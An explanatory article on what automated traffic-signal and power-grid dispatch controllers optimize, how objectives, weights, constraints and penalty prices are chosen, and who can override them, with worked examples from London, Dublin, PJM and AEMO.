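# Whose objectives automated infrastructure controllers optimize, and who can override them

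## What is an infrastructure controller, and where is its objective set?

An infrastructure controller is a system that measures the state of a shared service, such as a road network or power grid, and then sets its signals, flows or outputs. Some controllers act on their own, and others need a person to approve each step. Controllers run traffic lights and large power grids. In these grids, software calculates every few minutes how much each plant should produce, which engineers call dispatch. Some school districts plan their bus routes with related software. Each system has an objective, the quantity its builders made it minimize or maximize, such as total vehicle delay or total generation cost.

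Late in the evening, a pedestrian at a London crossing may press the button and have to wait even though the road is empty. The wait benefits nobody, and it results from a setting that somebody could have chosen differently. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, operates the lights. *Green Person Authority* (2021), a trial report by TfL engineers, explains that a typical standalone crossing normally gives vehicles a green light until a pedestrian asks to cross. At 18 crossings, TfL reversed this, so the lights stay green for pedestrians until a detector picks up an approaching vehicle.

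### The control loop

At the reversed crossings, detectors in each lane sense whether a vehicle is coming. The controller compares that reading with its rule, which is to keep the pedestrian light green unless a vehicle approaches. If the lights no longer fit the rule, the controller changes them after a safety clearance period. Then the detectors check again. Control engineers call this cycle a closed loop. A signal on a plain timer runs open-loop, changing on schedule whether or not anyone is there.

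A lone crossing can manage with a rule like that. A controller with a whole corridor of junctions, or a few hundred power plants, has many possible settings at every step and needs some way to rank them, which is the job of the objective. A constraint is a limit that the controller must respect whatever the objective would favour. The US Congress put both into one sentence in a 2005 statute, which GovInfo, the federal document service, publishes. It defined economic dispatch as producing "energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers" within the operational limits of plants and lines. Cost is the objective there and the operational limits are constraints. (Congress wrote the definition for a study it had ordered. It was not an instruction to grid operators.)

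A controller can account for a group's interests in its objective or through a constraint, and the choice matters a good deal. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes both approaches for pedestrians in max-pressure control, a method that gives green to the traffic movement with the greatest build-up. One design keeps the vehicle-based objective and limits how long a pedestrian may have to wait. Another includes pedestrians in the pressure calculation itself. In simulation, the second design produced less total delay per person on the road at every level of vehicle traffic tested. The constraint design could handle heavier vehicle traffic if the permitted wait was long enough. But a constraint only caps the wait, so under a 60-second limit, a 10-second wait scores no better than a 59-second one.

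A weight is a number that sets how much one part of an objective counts against another. The choice of unit can also act as a weight. If the objective counts vehicles, a bus with 40 people counts the same as a car with one. The experimental controller in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) counts each traveller equally, so a full bus tends to get through sooner even without a priority rule for buses. The controller also needed two explicit weights, which someone had to choose, to balance delay near a junction against delay across the network.

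The same design uses a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Passengers care about how late they arrive, but the controller counts how many of them are in vehicles moving slower than 0.02 km/h (about a third of a metre per minute) at a given moment. Passengers on a bus moving at 1 km/h are therefore not counted as delayed. The designers acknowledge that their count does not directly measure accumulated delay or travel time. The count also covers only people in vehicles, whereas the delay measure in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) adds pedestrians and divides by the total number of travellers.

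### The layers at which people set an objective

The highest body that might be responsible for the London walker's wait is Parliament, which in the *Traffic Management Act 2004* gave local traffic authorities in England and Wales the duty of securing "the expeditious movement of traffic". Parliament chose quick movement as the aim, subject to an authority's other obligations. The Act defines "traffic" to include pedestrians, so Parliament did not rank walkers below drivers. It left open how many seconds of a walker's time equal how many of a driver's, and each authority has to determine its own objectives for different roads.

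An agency then turns the aim into measures. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second, says that most operators judge signal timings by stops and delays. They do so partly because these figures respond most to changes in timing, and partly because they are "the most obvious improvements that motorists will observe". The second reason is a value choice about whose approval the agency wants. FHWA's later *Traffic Signal Management Plans* warns that the measure an agency selects will affect which strategies it then selects. The National Academies' *Performance-Based Management of Traffic Signals* therefore recommends that agencies first identify the users and rank their priorities, then choose objectives, and then choose measures.

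An agency that has chosen to minimize delay must still decide how to combine the delays of different drivers. Suppose one timing plan makes nineteen drivers on the main road wait 10 seconds each and one driver on a side street wait 120. Another makes all twenty wait 20 seconds. The first plan has a lower total delay (310 seconds against 400) and a lower average, but the second has a shorter maximum wait and distributes delay equally. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) scores signal controllers on all four measures and links each to a view of fairness, such as total delay to utilitarianism and the longest wait to the philosopher John Rawls. One of the paper's redesigned controllers improved on all four in simulation, so the measures need not conflict.

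Suppliers also make choices, mostly through what their software calculates and leaves out. Kittelson, an engineering consultancy whose staff co-wrote the National Academies' *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), reports that the usual signal-timing tools do not calculate delay for pedestrians or cyclists. It adds that at some junctions the average vehicle waits 20 seconds and the average pedestrian 80, which goes unnoticed because nobody reports the pedestrian figure. In *Multimodal Intersection Signal Timing Considerations Framework, Performance Measures, and Case Study*, Cesme, Hayes and Wang (2023) drew up a morning timing plan for 12 junctions in Arlington, Virginia, and scored it with tools that included bus delay, crosswalk delay and the stress of crossing. It scored 4.5% better than the existing plan. On vehicle delay alone, which is all an ordinary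 tool would have shown, the same plan scored 3.7% worse.

Sometimes a supplier has to add an option before a city can choose it. SCOOT is an adaptive system that continually alters signal timings as traffic changes. TRL's *Pedestrian SCOOT System* describes how TRL had to modify it before London could vary crossing times with the number of people waiting.

Engineers adjust a controller's settings after the supplier delivers it. In the London trial, some crossings had a setting called "revert at max", which forced the lights back to green for pedestrians once steady traffic had kept the road's light green for a set maximum time. Drivers ran red lights markedly more often during five of the survey periods, all at crossings with this setting. TfL's engineers thought that drivers either believed the crossing was faulty or would not accept the service it gave them, so they switched the setting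 off everywhere. The decision was defensible, but it means that where cars keep coming, pedestrians have to press the button to get a green light, as at any other crossing.

Sensors come last, and they limit everything above them, because a controller cannot count what no sensor detects. A wire loop under the road registers a car without the driver doing anything. A pedestrian has to press a button, and one press looks the same whether one person is waiting or thirty. Lacking better data, researchers in Portland, Oregon, used button presses as a proxy for crossing demand in work published by NITC, a transport research centre. People who avoid an unpleasant crossing never press the button, so their absence looks like a lack of demand. When a city chooses which detectors to buy first, it is therefore choosing whose arrival is counted automatically. In January TfL (2026) announced more cameras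 that use AI to distinguish people walking, cycling or using wheelchairs from taxis and lorries, which its older monitoring could not do.

The law, then, is not much to blame when a pedestrian has to wait at an empty road. TfL could change the signals' resting state, and did so at 18 sites with new software, extra detectors and new communication lines, for a total of £554,000, or about £31,000 each. Yet aims set at the top are slow to change how signals work on the street. In May TfL (2026) restated the mayor's ambition that people should make 80% of trips in London on foot, by bicycle or by public transport by 2041. On the same day Lancefield (2026), in *Car bans coming for 200 more roads outside schools in London*, reported that 18 crossings rested on green for pedestrians, the same number as five years before, in a city with 6,400 sets of signals. A milder change has reached 472 crossings,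 which now turn green for a pedestrian straight after the button press if nobody has used them in the previous 30 seconds.

### Acting alone and recommending

SCOOT changes traffic lights without anyone approving each change. People choose its settings beforehand and look at the results afterwards. By contrast, in the process FHWA's manual describes, software drafts a timing plan from traffic counts, engineers install it and adjust it on the street, and the agency reviews it every three to five years.

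When a controller only recommends plans, a person sees each one before it takes effect. How much safer this is depends on what the person is shown. If the software reports only vehicle delay, the engineer approves plans without seeing how long pedestrians will wait. Kittelson argues that merely reporting pedestrian delay makes engineers more aware of the problem, which seems right, and it costs far less than rebuilding the controller.

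### Four kinds of override

An override is any act that replaces the controller's decision. Four kinds are common in infrastructure, and they differ in who acts, how fast, and whether the override still has an effect the next day.

**An operator can set the objective in real time.** After a crash, a traffic operator can manually select an incident plan, which applies at every junction in that section of the network. TfL can also switch the pedestrian-first setting on or off from its central control system.

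Users can override some controllers on the spot, as when a householder turns the air conditioning back up after the utility has turned it down. A pedestrian's button only sends a request, and the controller still sets when the signal changes. The pedestrian can, however, cross on red. According to US guidance from 2000, cited by Kittelson, this becomes very likely once the average wait passes 60 seconds. Disobedience can even lead to changes in the settings, as it did with London's drivers and "revert at max".

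An official can set the objective in an emergency. The US energy secretary, for example, can order a power plant to keep running when dispatch would leave it idle. British road law has a similar power. Under the *Traffic Management Act 2004*, a minister can appoint a "traffic director" to take over functions from a failing authority and pursue objectives that the minister sets. But the minister must first give notice and allow the authority time to respond, which makes the power far too slow for an emergency such as a flood.

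**A political body can change the objective itself.** German road law used to put the easy flow of car traffic first, and opponents of new cycle and bus lanes went to court on that basis, according to Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. An amending act of 12 July 2024 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Zehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, 2024) lets authorities weigh climate, health and urban development as well. A measure no longer has to improve safety or traffic flow to be lawful, but it must not make the roads less safe, according to heise online's *Federal Council approves law reform*. The reform concerns measures such as bus lanes and 30 km/h zones more than signal software, but it is the same kind of act as the Minnesota legislature's intervention against motorway ramp meters in 2000.

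An operator's incident plan replaces the controller's usual objective only until the incident ends. A new law applies to every later decision, but it can't be passed quickly enough to affect this evening's queue.

### Why shared infrastructure is different

Nobody can switch to a rival set of traffic lights, and very few households can leave the grid, whereas a driver who dislikes a navigation app can delete it. A company selling an ordinary product loses the customers it serves badly, but the operator of a junction loses nothing when a pedestrian waits 80 seconds, and may never learn of the wait.

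Shortening one person's wait often also lengthens another's. The Portland researchers simulated three junctions and compared coordinated signals, which keep vehicles moving from one green to the next, with signals that each run independently. Pedestrians always waited less with independent signals. Delay for all users combined was also lower with independent signals in light to medium traffic, but in heavy traffic it was lower with coordination, regardless of the number of pedestrians. In the max-pressure simulations, reducing the maximum wait allowed for pedestrians similarly increased delay for vehicles.

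Some defaults waste time that no one is using. The crossings in *Green Person Authority* gave pedestrians an average of 56 more minutes of green in a 12-hour day. The worst slowdown at any site was 9 seconds for buses and 11 for general traffic, and TfL attributed both to normal fluctuation. Sites with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in the 12 hours gained 60 to 120 minutes of pedestrian green, while busier sites gained 10 to 35. TfL did not calculate journey times for cyclists. At Bishopsgate, which had far more cyclists than the other sites, so many more began riding through the red light that TfL switched the new setting off.

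## What do traffic signals optimize?

Most adaptive traffic signals count vehicles. The two dominant systems are SCOOT, which London and many other cities use, and SCATS, which the New South Wales roads department built for Sydney in the early 1970s. Together they run more than 60,000 junctions, according to *FairSCOSCA*. SCOOT's objective is to reduce predicted vehicle delays and stops. SCATS evens out how fully traffic uses the green time on competing approaches, as a proxy for delay. In their basic form, both systems account for pedestrians through constraints, such as a minimum time to cross, but their objectives don't include pedestrians' waiting time.

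### Cycle, split and offset

Engineers describe signal timings with three quantities. The cycle is the time the lights take to go through their whole sequence once. The split is how the green time in a cycle is divided between the streets. The offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next. If cars take 20 seconds to drive between two junctions, an offset of 20 seconds lets them arrive on green.

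An offset only works if both junctions repeat at the same interval, so SCOOT and SCATS put neighbouring junctions into groups that share a cycle. A pedestrian crossing in such a group usually gets its cycle from the busiest junction, however quiet its own stretch of road is. (SCOOT can run a crossing at half the group's cycle, which gives people two chances to cross instead of one.)

### How SCOOT adjusts the lights

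*The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1995), a Traffic Advisory Leaflet from Britain's transport department for local authorities, describes how the SCOOT software times traffic signals. Its detectors are usually at the start of each stretch of road, so the software can predict when vehicles will reach the stop line. It then estimates how a small change in timing would affect vehicle delays and stops across the group of signals.

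Each time the lights are due to change, SCOOT can make the change one to four seconds earlier or later. Once per cycle, it can shift a junction's offset by four seconds. Every five minutes, or more often if traffic is building up quickly, it can lengthen or shorten the cycle for a whole group of junctions by 4, 8 or 16 seconds. It does this to keep traffic at the group's most heavily loaded junction at about 90% of the capacity that the green time provides. The steps are small because earlier systems switched between whole timing plans, and the switching itself disrupted traffic.

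Operators can change which traffic SCOOT favours. From version 2.3, they could give extra weight to particular roads, such as ones with many buses. Version 2.4 added "gating", which holds traffic back on one road so that a queue doesn't form on a more critical one. Kingston town centre and Southampton both used gating, and in Southampton it gave buses priority. Gating may well reduce total delay, but it does so by making drivers queue on roads that operators choose.

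Developers have since added features for other road users. TRL, which created SCOOT, introduced strategies for pedestrian crossings in one release and pedestrian priority at junctions in the next. It first tested its pedestrian sensors outside Balham and Tooting Bec Underground stations in London. London's engineers also adapted the system to help only buses that are running late, and cut delays for cyclists on segregated tracks by about 6%, according to *Saving time for bus*. But they were adding to software designed around cars. When Transport for London ordered a replacement in 2018, its *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management* described the existing system as "struggling to optimise effectively for everyone".

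### Degree of saturation in SCATS

SCATS puts its detectors at the stop line. McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, explains how the software turns their readings into a degree of saturation (DS):

DS = (g − (T − n·t)) / g

Here g is the green time and n is the number of vehicles that crossed. T is the total time during the green when no vehicle was over the detector, and t is the average gap between vehicles when the lane is flowing at its best. Even closely spaced cars leave gaps, so n·t of the empty time is unavoidable, and the rest, T − n·t, is wasted green.

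Suppose a light is green for 40 seconds, 15 cars cross, and the detector is empty for 28 seconds. If the best gap, t, is 1.2 seconds per car, 18 of the empty seconds were unavoidable (15 × 1.2) and the other 10 were wasted. Traffic used 30 of the 40 seconds, so the DS is 75%. A South African signals manual on SARTSMA's website defines the same quantity more simply, as used green divided by available green. SCATS calculates t from the highest flow each detector has recorded.

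SCATS sets the split by predicting the degree of saturation that each of several small changes would produce in each phase, then picking the change with the lowest maximum across phases. In McCann's example, one phase has 56% of the time and is 82% saturated, and the other has 44% and is 70% saturated. Moving three percentage points of the time to the first phase brings the saturation levels to 78% and 75%.

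This rule partly protects side streets, because a street with plenty of green time has a low DS and loses some of that time to the others. In the *FairSCOSCA* simulations, the longest delay for any vehicle averaged 878 seconds under a controller modelled on SCOOT and SCATS, compared with 1,247 seconds under max-pressure control and 2,677 with fixed timings. But the DS doesn't measure waiting time, so a single car that waits 80 seconds on an otherwise empty side street barely affects it, and a pedestrian doesn't affect it at all.

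The cycle length also depends on saturation, and Dublin's settings favour main roads. Cycles usually range from 40 to 120 seconds, and only main-road approaches can lengthen them. In one group of junctions, a degree of saturation of 88% produces a 100-second cycle and 96% produces a 120-second one. The software interpolates between these values, so 90% produces a 105-second cycle. Every second above 100 is added to the main road's green.

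Engineers can also multiply any approach's degree of saturation (DS) by a weight. With a weight of 80%, an approach that is 90% saturated counts as 72%. This weight can determine whose congestion counts more, although its name in SCATS, "calibration factor", suggests a correction for a faulty sensor. Dublin commonly fixes the cycle along main routes by timetable at peak times, so the cycle doesn't adapt to traffic there during those hours.

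### Why the target is about 90%

A junction needs spare capacity because cars arrive in random bunches. Without it, the junction cannot clear the queue left by a cycle in which unusually many cars arrive. Webster's formula, a standard estimate of signal delay from 1958, gives the extra delay per vehicle from this randomness as x² / (2q(1 − x)), where x is the degree of saturation (arrivals as a share of capacity) and q is the number of vehicles arriving per second. For 600 cars an hour, the extra delay is about 10 seconds per car at 80% saturation, 24 at 90% and 54 at 95%.

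A target well below 90% would leave more green time unused, while one much above it would make delays unstable. The version of the two systems in *FairSCOSCA* lengthens the cycle above 92.5% and shortens it below 87.5%. The gap between these thresholds stops the cycle from constantly lengthening and shortening.

### Why long cycles suit vehicles

Each change of lights wastes a few seconds while one stream stops and another starts. A longer cycle means fewer changes per hour, so the lights are green for more of the hour. If each cycle loses 10 seconds, the lights are green for 83% of a 60-second cycle and 92% of a 120-second cycle, so doubling the cycle increases the junction's capacity by 10%.

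This capacity comes with longer waits for pedestrians. Suppose they get a 10-second walk signal once per cycle and arrive at random. Their average wait is the square of the time without a walk signal, divided by twice the cycle length. This gives 21 seconds for the 60-second cycle and 50 seconds for the 120-second one, while the longest wait rises from 50 seconds to 110. The longer cycle may help drivers when the road is busy, but in light traffic it makes them wait longer too.

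In training slides, Transport for NSW, which develops SCATS, recommends shorter signal cycles for pedestrians but warns that they may delay drivers. It says that a balance in complex networks is "best achieved by trial and error", which seems to be how cities have usually done it.

### The engineers' case for minimizing vehicle delay

Traffic engineers have good reasons to focus on vehicles. A queue that outgrows its street blocks the junction behind it, so even traffic with a green light cannot move. Buses get stuck in the same queues. *London on the move* (2026), Transport for London's strategy for the city's streets, reports that bus speeds closely follow general traffic speeds. In many cities most travellers are also in cars, as the UK head of the signal supplier Yunex Traffic pointed out in ITS UK's *Bristol City Council adopts Yunex Traffic’s real-time adaptive traffic control technology*.

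Adaptive control has also saved drivers time. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet estimates that SCOOT reduces delay by about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed timings and 20% compared with typical ones, which go out of date as traffic changes. In a 1993 trial in Toronto, vehicle delay fell by 14% on average, and by 61% after a baseball game. The department published these figures to promote SCOOT to local authorities and gave none for pedestrians.

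Some engineers worry that cities will now overcorrect. In *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, from the Australian traffic planners' institute AITPM, a signal engineer welcomes the greater attention to pedestrians but warns against "myopic ideology".

These arguments are strongest at busy junctions. They show that a city should prevent any approach from becoming overloaded, which it can do with a constraint. They give much less reason to count a full bus the same as a car when the junction has spare capacity.

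### A worked junction

A hypothetical junction has a 90-second cycle, of which 80 seconds are green. Street A carries 600 cars an hour. Street B carries 200 cars and 20 buses an hour, and 400 pedestrians an hour cross during its green. Cars hold 1.2 people on average, and each bus holds 30. Street A therefore has 600 vehicles and 720 people an hour, and Street B has 220 vehicles and 1,240 people, including the pedestrians.

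Dividing the green time in proportion to vehicles gives street A 80 × 600/820, or about 58 seconds. If a bus takes up as much green time as a car, both streets are then 51% saturated, so SCATS would set roughly the same split. Dividing the green time in proportion to people gives street A 80 × 720/1,960, or about 29 seconds.

The second split gives A too little green time. If A can pass 1,800 cars per hour of green, 29.4 seconds of green in every 90 lets through about 588 cars an hour. But 600 arrive, so the queue grows by 12 cars an hour even with perfectly regular traffic, and by more with real traffic.

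The number of people on a street is a bad guide to how much green it needs. A bus with 30 passengers takes no longer to cross than an empty one, and pedestrians can cross side by side. But stopping the full bus makes more people wait. A better person-based objective is to minimize everyone's total waiting time, subject to a limit on saturation. A limit of 90% would guarantee street A at least 33 seconds of green. Within that limit, total waiting time is lowest under Webster's formula when street A has about 44 seconds.

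| How the green is divided | Green for A | Green for B | Saturation of A | Average wait per vehicle | Average wait per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to vehicles | 58 s | 22 s | 51% | 16 s | 24 s |
| In proportion to people | 29 s | 51 s | 102% | grows with the queue | grows with the queue |
| To minimize total waiting by people | 44 s | 36 s | 68% | 21 s | 20 s |

These estimates assume that pedestrians can start crossing at any point in B's green, which real signals don't allow, but the direction of the result is clear enough. Moving from the first split to the third shortens the average person's wait by about 4 seconds and lengthens the average vehicle's by about 5. Drivers on A lose most, as their wait rises from about 10 seconds to 22, while bus passengers on B wait 20 seconds instead of 34. A city has to decide whether it wants that trade, and it should choose the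 objective and the constraints together, because optimizing for an objective that sounds fair can overload a street.

### Rewards in learned signal control

Researchers increasingly train signal controllers with reinforcement learning. The software tries timings in a simulator and adjusts them to earn a higher score, called the reward. The reward is the controller's objective, so whoever writes it decides which road users the controller takes into account.

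*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* reviewed 44 studies that used this method to control several junctions at once. Only two included pedestrians in the reward, and the most common reward was based solely on vehicle queue length. The new method therefore still mostly optimizes the old objective, even though a simulator can count pedestrians as easily as cars.

Their own reward counts people. At each moment, it adds up the people in vehicles moving slower than 5 km/h and the people waiting to cross, and makes the total negative:

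reward = −(w_veh × delayed people in vehicles + w_ped × waiting pedestrians)

Both weights are 1, so a second of a pedestrian's time counts the same as a second of a driver's. The researchers tested the controller in a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. They used seven traffic scenarios, one of them without pedestrians, and ran each 20 times.

The controller produced the least total delay per person in all seven scenarios. In six of them, it beat the best alternative, excluding a simpler version of the same design, by 10% to 20%. The margin fell to just under 3% when traffic was close to the corridor's capacity, because road width then matters more than signal timing.

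Pedestrians did not always benefit. In the off-peak scenario, they waited 77 seconds on average, compared with 46 under a rival learned controller that delayed vehicles much more (156 seconds per vehicle against 98). Near capacity, they waited 63 seconds, compared with 42 under another rival. The researchers attribute this to there being far more people in vehicles than on foot. Counting everyone equally gives the larger group more influence over the total. To shorten pedestrian waits, a city could raise w_ped or cap the wait.

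Because the reward is a total, it also does not reflect how delay is distributed. The paper's claim to optimize equity is therefore somewhat overstated, although giving pedestrians equal weight is fairer than leaving them out.

The gains may be smaller in practice. The comparison left out SCATS, which runs Melbourne's signals, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. It did include fixed timings that made off-peak pedestrians wait more than five minutes on average, a very weak baseline. The controller also needs to know how many people are in each vehicle and at each crossing. The simulator provides exact counts, but most streets have no sensors that can.

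### Measuring fairness between drivers

*FairSCOSCA* addresses the distribution of delay more directly, although it considers only vehicles. One of its four measures, the Gini coefficient of delays, measures equality. It is 0 if every vehicle has the same delay and approaches 1 if a few vehicles bear almost all of it. Another measure, the average delay, follows the economist John Harsanyi, who judged arrangements by people's average welfare.

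The simulation covered five junctions on Schorndorfer Strasse in Esslingen, Germany, during an afternoon peak, with 20 runs per controller. Because SCOOT and SCATS are proprietary, the baseline was reconstructed from published descriptions. Two modifications were then tested. The first reduces the extra green a busy street would get if vehicles on the opposing street have built up a lot of waiting time. The penalty rises exponentially, so long waits count much more than short ones. The second helps vehicles that have just missed a green by shortening the other street's green by a fixed amount and returning that time in the next cycle.

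| Measure | Baseline | First modification | Second modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Longest delay | 878 s | 852 s | 808 s |
| Total travel time | 326 h | 314 h | 331 h |
| Average delay | 127 s | 114 s | 129 s |

On these figures, the first modification improves all four measures. But in the paper's breakdown by where vehicles started, average delay under that modification rises from 135 to 143 seconds for vehicles from the main road, and from 141 to 144 seconds for those from side roads. If those two groups cover all the traffic, the overall average cannot have fallen. The second modification's results are also inconsistent, because its longest delay falls in the main results but rises above 1,000 seconds in the breakdown.

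The paper does not explain the conflict, so its claim that fairness did not reduce efficiency is unproven. The improvements in the Gini coefficient and the longest delay are also small, and the longest delay varied by hundreds of seconds from run to run. The set of measures is probably the more useful contribution, and it would work just as well for pedestrians if someone recorded their waits.

### What cities are installing

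Pittsburgh's Surtrac signal system began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, which started a pilot at nine junctions in 2012. A computer at each junction groups approaching vehicles into clusters and schedules them as a factory schedules jobs, to minimize their total delay. It then sends the expected departures to neighbouring junctions, which use them in their own schedules. The designers chose to count vehicle delay and treat pedestrian crossing times as constraints. They also evaluated the system themselves, by timing drives through the area, and reported about 25% less travel time and 40% less waiting. These figures don't show how the system affected pedestrians.

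Google's Green Light, announced in 2023, uses driving data from Google Maps to model how traffic moves through a junction and recommends changes to the signal timing. The city's engineers decide whether to accept each recommendation and enter the accepted changes into their existing equipment. Google chose the aim of reducing stops and the emissions they cause, and it estimated the benefits at up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. Driving data doesn't record how long pedestrians wait, so an engineer who wants to protect them has to check how each recommendation would affect them.

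London is replacing SCOOT with Fusion, which Siemens Mobility (whose traffic business became Yunex Traffic) developed with Transport for London (TfL). Fusion is intended to divide green time between "all street users, including pedestrians, bicycles, buses and cars", according to TfL's *TfL and Yunex successfully complete world leading upgrade to London's traffic signal* (2024). When Fusion launched, ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, contrasted its "policy-driven" approach with SCOOT's aim of minimizing vehicle delay and stops. TfL planned to have Fusion at 500 sites by the end of the 2025/26 financial year, and plans to have it at 4,350 by the end of 2030/31.

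What Fusion counts depends on the sensors at each site. Andy Hamilton, who leads Fusion at Yunex, says in *Next-gen adaptive traffic management* that it can start with a city's existing SCOOT detectors and add data on pedestrians, cyclists and buses later. Until a city adds pedestrian data, Fusion has little more information about pedestrians than SCOOT had.

Changing the objective was also difficult. The developers wanted to move away from degree of saturation, which they considered outdated and too focused on vehicles. They first tried a set of performance indicators, but at the London test sites this made cycles longer when traffic was light and there was least reason to keep anyone waiting. They found the problem only because they had tested the system on real streets, and they then switched to measuring underused green time.

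The authority that buys a traffic signal system sets its priorities. In Bristol, signal engineers at the council's operations centre can favour certain modes of transport "depending on policy choices", according to ITS UK. Transport for London's (TfL's) strategy puts active travel and buses first in central London but doesn't say how much weight each mode gets. Londoners cannot judge those weights unless TfL publishes them.

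The reported gains come from organizations with an interest in the system. Hamilton reported that journey times in Hampshire fell by 3% to 14%, according to the trade publisher Intertraffic. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *New technology to slash delays and boost bus reliability* (2025) gives an early result from one junction, where average daily delay fell by almost a third. TfL, which receives a share of the revenue when other cities buy the system, expects journey times in London to improve by 5% to 14%, but doesn't explain in its strategy how it reached that range.

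Transport for London (TfL) instead wrote in its announcement of the same plan that the changes could reduce *delays* by up to 14%, a much smaller benefit. On a 20-minute trip with 6 minutes of delay, a 14% cut in delay saves about 50 seconds, compared with nearly 3 minutes for a 14% cut in the whole journey. Traffic Technology Today repeated the delay figure and TfL's estimate of £1 billion in benefits from shorter journeys. None of these figures shows separately how much less time pedestrians will spend waiting to cross.

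## What does power-grid dispatch optimize?

Dispatch software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand with the plants and lines available. It represents households as an amount of demand to supply, much as SCOOT represents pedestrians as a minimum crossing time. This works well for households when power is plentiful, because the software has to supply everyone. In a shortage, the software determines how much demand goes unmet, but grid operators and local utilities decide whose, under separate rules.

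### The cheapest plan within limits

Engineers call the method security-constrained economic dispatch. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, publishes its version in Patel and Marcino's *Energy and Ancillary Service Co-Optimization Formulation* (2022). In simplified form, the software chooses each plant's output to

minimize: Σ (offer price × output) + cost of reserves + penalties for broken constraints

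subject to these constraints:

- total output, after losses in the lines, equals forecast demand
- the flow on each line stays within that line's limit
- each plant's output plus its reserve stays within its capacity
- total reserve meets the required amount

Reserves are plants ready to produce more within minutes if another plant fails. The software also limits each plant to the change in output it can physically make in five minutes.

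PJM's full objective subtracts the value that some large buyers place on power, as shown by their bids. An overview by PJM therefore describes the aim as minimizing production cost or, in a market, maximizing "social welfare", which is what buyers would pay minus what sellers ask. Very few households bid, so nearly all of them are counted in the demand forecast, and the objective doesn't include what power is worth to them.

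A plant's offer can differ from the cost of its power. The owner may ask for more than the fuel costs, and the harm that the plant's smoke does to people nearby counts only if a government makes the owner pay for it.

### How local prices arise

Suppose a small grid has two 100 MW plants, one offering power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the other at $60. When demand is 150 MW, the software runs the cheaper plant at full output and takes 50 MW from the other, at a total cost of $5,000 an hour. One more megawatt would have to come from the second plant, so the price is $60 per MWh, and buyers pay it for all 150 MW.

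Buyers pay $9,000 for power that the plants offered for $5,000, and the extra $4,000 goes to the owner of the cheap plant. Economists defend this arrangement because it rewards cheap plants and gives owners less reason to inflate their offers. But software that minimizes the total cost of the offers it accepts does not necessarily minimize people's bills.

Now suppose the cheap plant is in the west, the expensive plant and all the customers are in the east, and the line between them can carry only 80 MW. The eastern plant then has to produce the other 70 MW, which raises the total cost to $5,800. An extra megawatt of demand would cost $20 in the west, where the cheap plant has spare capacity, but $60 in the east, where only the expensive plant can supply it. The two places therefore have different prices, although the same software serves both.

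The difference comes from what economists call a shadow price, the amount by which the total cost would change if a constraint moved by one unit. One more megawatt of line capacity would save $40 here. Patel and Marcino give the general formula:

local price = energy price − loss price + congestion price

The energy price is the shadow price of the rule that supply must equal demand. If the west is the reference point and the lines lose no power, the eastern price is $20 for energy plus $40 for congestion. On a real network, power spreads over many paths, so the congestion price is the sum of the shadow prices of all the full lines, each multiplied by the share of an extra megawatt that would flow along that line.

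*Locational Marginal Pricing*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, describes a similar case that PJM used to explain the method to federal regulators. Three cities needed a total of 900 MW, but the cheapest plan overloaded one line, so the operator had to choose a more expensive plan.

### When there isn't enough power

With no line limit and demand raised to 230 MW, both plants run at full output and 30 MW goes unserved. The plants' offers come to $8,000 an hour. If the software adds a penalty of $5,000 for each unserved megawatt-hour, the total is $158,000 an hour.

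That total of unserved power, like a total of vehicle delay, leaves out how people share the burden. It is the same whether the 30 MW would have supplied a hospital, a smelter or 15,000 homes, and whether one district loses power for ten hours or ten districts lose it in turn for an hour each.

The penalty still has to be high enough. If it were only $40, then at 150 MW of demand the software would leave customers 50 MW short and the second plant idle, because the penalty would be $2,000 and running the plant would cost $3,000.

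### Penalty prices as a ranked list

A penalty price is the cost that dispatch software assigns to breaking a constraint. Together, the penalty prices determine which constraints give way first when the software cannot satisfy them all. Australia's grid and market operator, AEMO, publishes its list for the country's eastern and southern states. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) gives each penalty as a multiple of the highest price the market allows. These are some of the entries, starting with what gives way first:

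| Constraint | Penalty (multiple of price cap) | What happens if it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on financial shortfalls from flows between regions | 2 | The market settlement loses money |
| Frequency reserves | 4–10 | The grid recovers more slowly from a failure |
| Secure limits on line heating | 30 | The next failure could overload a line |
| Secure limits on stability | 35 | The next failure could destabilize the grid |
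| Supplying a region's demand | 150 | Customers lose power |
| Satisfactory network limits | 360 | Equipment exceeds its safe maximum |
| How fast plants can change output | 1,155 | The plan asks for something plants can't do |

When the software breaks a limit, it multiplies a penalty by the number of megawatts over the limit. Nearly all the penalties are above the price cap because AEMO wants the software to use every available offer first.

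In the two-plant grid, suppose the operator also wants 20 MW of reserve and demand is 190 MW. Supplying everyone leaves only 10 MW in reserve. With AEMO's multiples, the software would supply everyone and leave the reserve 10 MW short, because the penalty for that shortfall is far smaller than the penalty for 10 MW of unserved demand.

Under this ranking, the software reduces everyone's protection against the next failure before it cuts anyone off, but it cuts customers off before it pushes equipment past its safe maximum. The order seems sensible, since damaged equipment could cause a much larger blackout. AEMO allows heating limits to be exceeded before stability limits because a line usually takes well over five minutes to overheat, which gives the operator time to respond.

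AEMO raised the penalty for unserved demand from 65 to 150 times the price cap so that the software would sacrifice five reserve services at four plants before cutting off customers. The penalties for those services add up to 37 times the cap, or 148 for four plants, and 150 is just above that. The figure doesn't come from a study of how outages affect people. The software applies it to a whole region's shortfall, so households, hospitals and factories have no separate weights.

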